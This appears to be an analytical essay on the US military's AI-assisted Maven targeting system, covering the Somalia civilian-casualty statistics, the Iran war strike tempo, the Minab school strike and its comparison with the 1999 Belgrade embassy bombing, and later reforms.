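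*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes the steps. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, ranked by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

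Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and get suggested courses of action. The company Anthropic has supplied the model, Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, although reports indicated American forces were using Claude through Maven in Iran.

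A person still approves each strike, but the steps around that approval can be automatic. After talking to Palantir's representatives, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once an operator approves a target, parts of the software can make the remaining connections between the sensor and the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets on a phone or tablet.

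Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that before this software, people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave an analyst 18 minutes for analysis, or 1.8 minutes for each of ten targets. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could spend an hour on each of those targets, or 1.8 minutes on each of 333 targets. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Whether it does depends on how a command uses the time saved.

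According to CSIS, the claim that twenty people with Maven can match a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. The 2,000 figure is close to the size of the entire air operations centre in 2003, where most people did work other than targeting. If it includes the whole centre, the comparison greatly exaggerates the reduction in staff. The exercises also involved no real civilians, and the 2003 centre killed none of the fifty leaders it attacked, despite its speed.

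According to Airwars, snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. Manson's book gives a similar figure for the first models in unfamiliar terrain, with accuracy sometimes below 10 per cent. Neither account specifies whether the software missed real targets or marked things that were not targets. Both errors waste analysts' time, but only the second directly endangers civilians. The current models have presumably improved.

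### The Somalia study

American forces introduced Maven's computer vision at an air base in Somalia in December 2017. They had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, there for more than a decade. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

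| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from additional strikes and 19 from deadlier ones.

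The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. If strikes are independent, a difference as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would occur by chance about one time in four even if the danger per strike had not changed.

The rules had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that American forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama years a suspected member also had to be a threat to the United States. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

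The first two-year period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules but without Maven. Comparing those nine months with the months immediately after December 2017 would better isolate the software's effect, though there might be too few strikes to draw a conclusion. Knowing which strikes used the software would also help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, has warned in another context that Airwars' Somalia data can mislead people about trends if they ignore its caveats.

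Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are not evidence that Maven increased the harm in each strike either. A tool for finding more targets would be expected to lead to more strikes, but looser rules would also have produced them. Palantir told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians.

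A later case shows how hard it is to trace the software's role in a single death. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. A spokesperson first told Airwars that nothing indicated the use of AI in that strike, and then that the military could not tell whether the strike had hit one of the 85 targets.

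### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to CSIS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These similar figures do not prove that American forces bombed whatever the software proposed. Some suggested targets may not have been struck, and staff may have used the software only to choose an aircraft for some strikes.

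A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. If each review took an hour, staff would have had about 42 under way at any moment, which a large command could manage. Staff could also have completed many reviews before the war, since some target files were years old.

Large air forces could attack on the scale of the first day before they had software like Maven, if they had prepared their target lists. Hamre told Congress in 1999 that American forces had handled 2,000 strikes a night against Iraq in 1991. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the two counts may use different units, since a target can need several strikes. The software's main advantage is probably that fewer people can add new targets faster.

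Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an essay for Foreign Policy in Focus, that the United States carried out a total of 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. At the first day's rate, that many strikes would have taken less than two weeks. The pace probably fell later, unless several strikes counted as one target.

### The school in Minab

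On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The target was supposed to be a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system.

Years earlier, an American intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note about them. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: people missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that the military's databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although it was operating as a school.

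The databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school.

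Estimates of the death toll range from 155 to 182. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while Hudson found that Iranian authorities gave figures from 155 to more than 175. A United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). All these totals exceed the 105 confirmed deaths in the coalition's bombing of the house in al-Jadida. Reports of about 120 deaths in this strike refer to children only.

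Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that this stage almost always starts immediately after a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. One source attributed the delay to "damage control". A year earlier, the agency's third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president's claims of success, and the agency's director had later lost his job.

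A US official gave CNN another reason, saying that an independent investigation under a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not take place together. One of CNN's sources disagreed. The official's reason seems weak, because an assessment of images and intelligence would have given the investigator more evidence.

The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. CNN's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American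 attack. President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by late October.

### Belgrade and Minab compared

The Minab strike resembles the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy. In both cases, American forces attacked a fixed place and hit what they aimed at, and the government already had the information that would have prevented the mistake.

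| | Belgrade, 7 May 1999 | Minab, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | A military supply headquarters | A Revolutionary Guard naval base |
| Mistake | An officer chose the wrong building | An old description of the site was wrong |
| Correct information | A 1997 intelligence report and the telephone book | An analyst's note written years before |
| Why it did not help | Nobody copied it into the databases | People missed it, and the systems were unconnected |
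| Warning to approvers | None in the target file | Warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date |
| Time available | Several weeks | Reportedly a rush at the start of the war |
| Pace of the campaign | About 900 targets in 78 days | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| Official explanation | Given to China within six weeks | Unpublished after nearly eight months |

The most important difference is in the warnings. The reviewers in 1999 did not know that the embassy's coordinates were an estimate, so they had no particular reason to doubt them. Hamre wanted future target files to state how confident the analyst was. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders in 2026 had a similar warning and went ahead. Recording doubt in a database protects people only if a commander must have someone look at the site again before dismissing it.

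The Yugoslavia tribunal's committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the embassy bombing because another agency had given them wrong information. Commanders who knew that their information was old could not rely on that argument so easily. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Criminal responsibility would depend largely on what the warnings said about the site and whether the person who approved the strike saw them. A general warning about Iranian targets would be weaker evidence against that person than one attached to the school's entry.

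Haste mattered less in Belgrade than in Minab. In Belgrade, it influenced who nominated the target and why staff neglected the databases, but there was time to call someone who knew the city. In Minab, the sources partly attribute the decision itself to haste. The attacker largely imposed that haste on itself, since the site was not going to move. Taking a few more hours to examine a recent image would have been a feasible precaution, unless the delay would have given the enemy some real advantage.

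Better databases were the main reform after 1999, but agencies tended to neglect their upkeep, and the failure in Minab was again in the databases. Software has since made it much faster to use old entries, but people still have to correct them.

### The dispute over the software's part

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Retired General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision on a target that a machine recommended, as happened in each of the 20-second reviews in Gaza.

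Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, and that commanders decide whether to strike. But Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former director of the agency that supplied Maven's computer vision, said in 2025 that the system could make 1,000 decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield", as Airwars reports. He may have meant that the software sorts possible targets before a person sees them, which would still give it considerable influence over which targets that person reviews.

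Crootof argues that the Pentagon's decision-making process, rather than the technology, is mainly at fault. She thinks bad data probably caused the strike, though AI can spread the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed. She points out that the Pentagon had scrapped much of its programme for preventing such errors.

She also disputes the idea that preventing mistakes makes an armed force less effective. A missile that hits a school instead of a naval base has failed to hit its military target. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions there succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

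Crootof is probably right about the origin of the error. The entry was wrong before anyone put it into Maven, and planners in 1999 or 2003 could have bombed the school from the same file. But the software may still have made the strike more likely. Suppose a database holds 1,000 old entries, ten of which are now schools or homes. A staff that can prepare only 100 entries for attack, chosen at random, will include one of the ten on average, while a staff that can prepare all 1,000 will include all ten unless it uses the time saved to check them.

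To settle the matter, investigators would need to know whether the software ranked the site highly or only displayed it, whether the warning about old data appeared on the approver's screen, and how long anyone had the file open. A computer system could easily record all this, but no such records are public. The available evidence supports outdated data and hurried approval as causes, while the software's contribution is uncertain.

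### Central Command's changes

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's account of Bloomberg's reporting in September 2026, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

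The public information is probably the most useful addition, because a school's website or a local news story is independent evidence. Software that rereads the same database will find the same wrong entry, much as reviewers in 1999 compared the embassy's coordinates with a record that came from the original estimate. Public information is less helpful for homes and shelters, which it rarely mentions, and an enemy could plant false information to protect a real base.

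Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person still has to change the entry after the software flags a mistake. If the system flags one target in ten on a day with 1,000 targets, analysts have 100 cases to resolve before the strikes. Commanders who bypassed warnings in February could bypass these too, unless a flag stops the strike until somebody has checked. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

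Hudson suggests borrowing a rule from software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem. The Pentagon has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after a strike that gravely harms civilians. In March, while the Minab inquiry was still under way, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives the system long-term funding.

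After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites with equally old intelligence until someone had looked at a recent image of each, while crews continued to attack missile launchers they could see. Such a rule would be more practical than a complete halt after every serious mistake, which would be hard to accept in a war because an enemy could prepare its next attack in the meantime.
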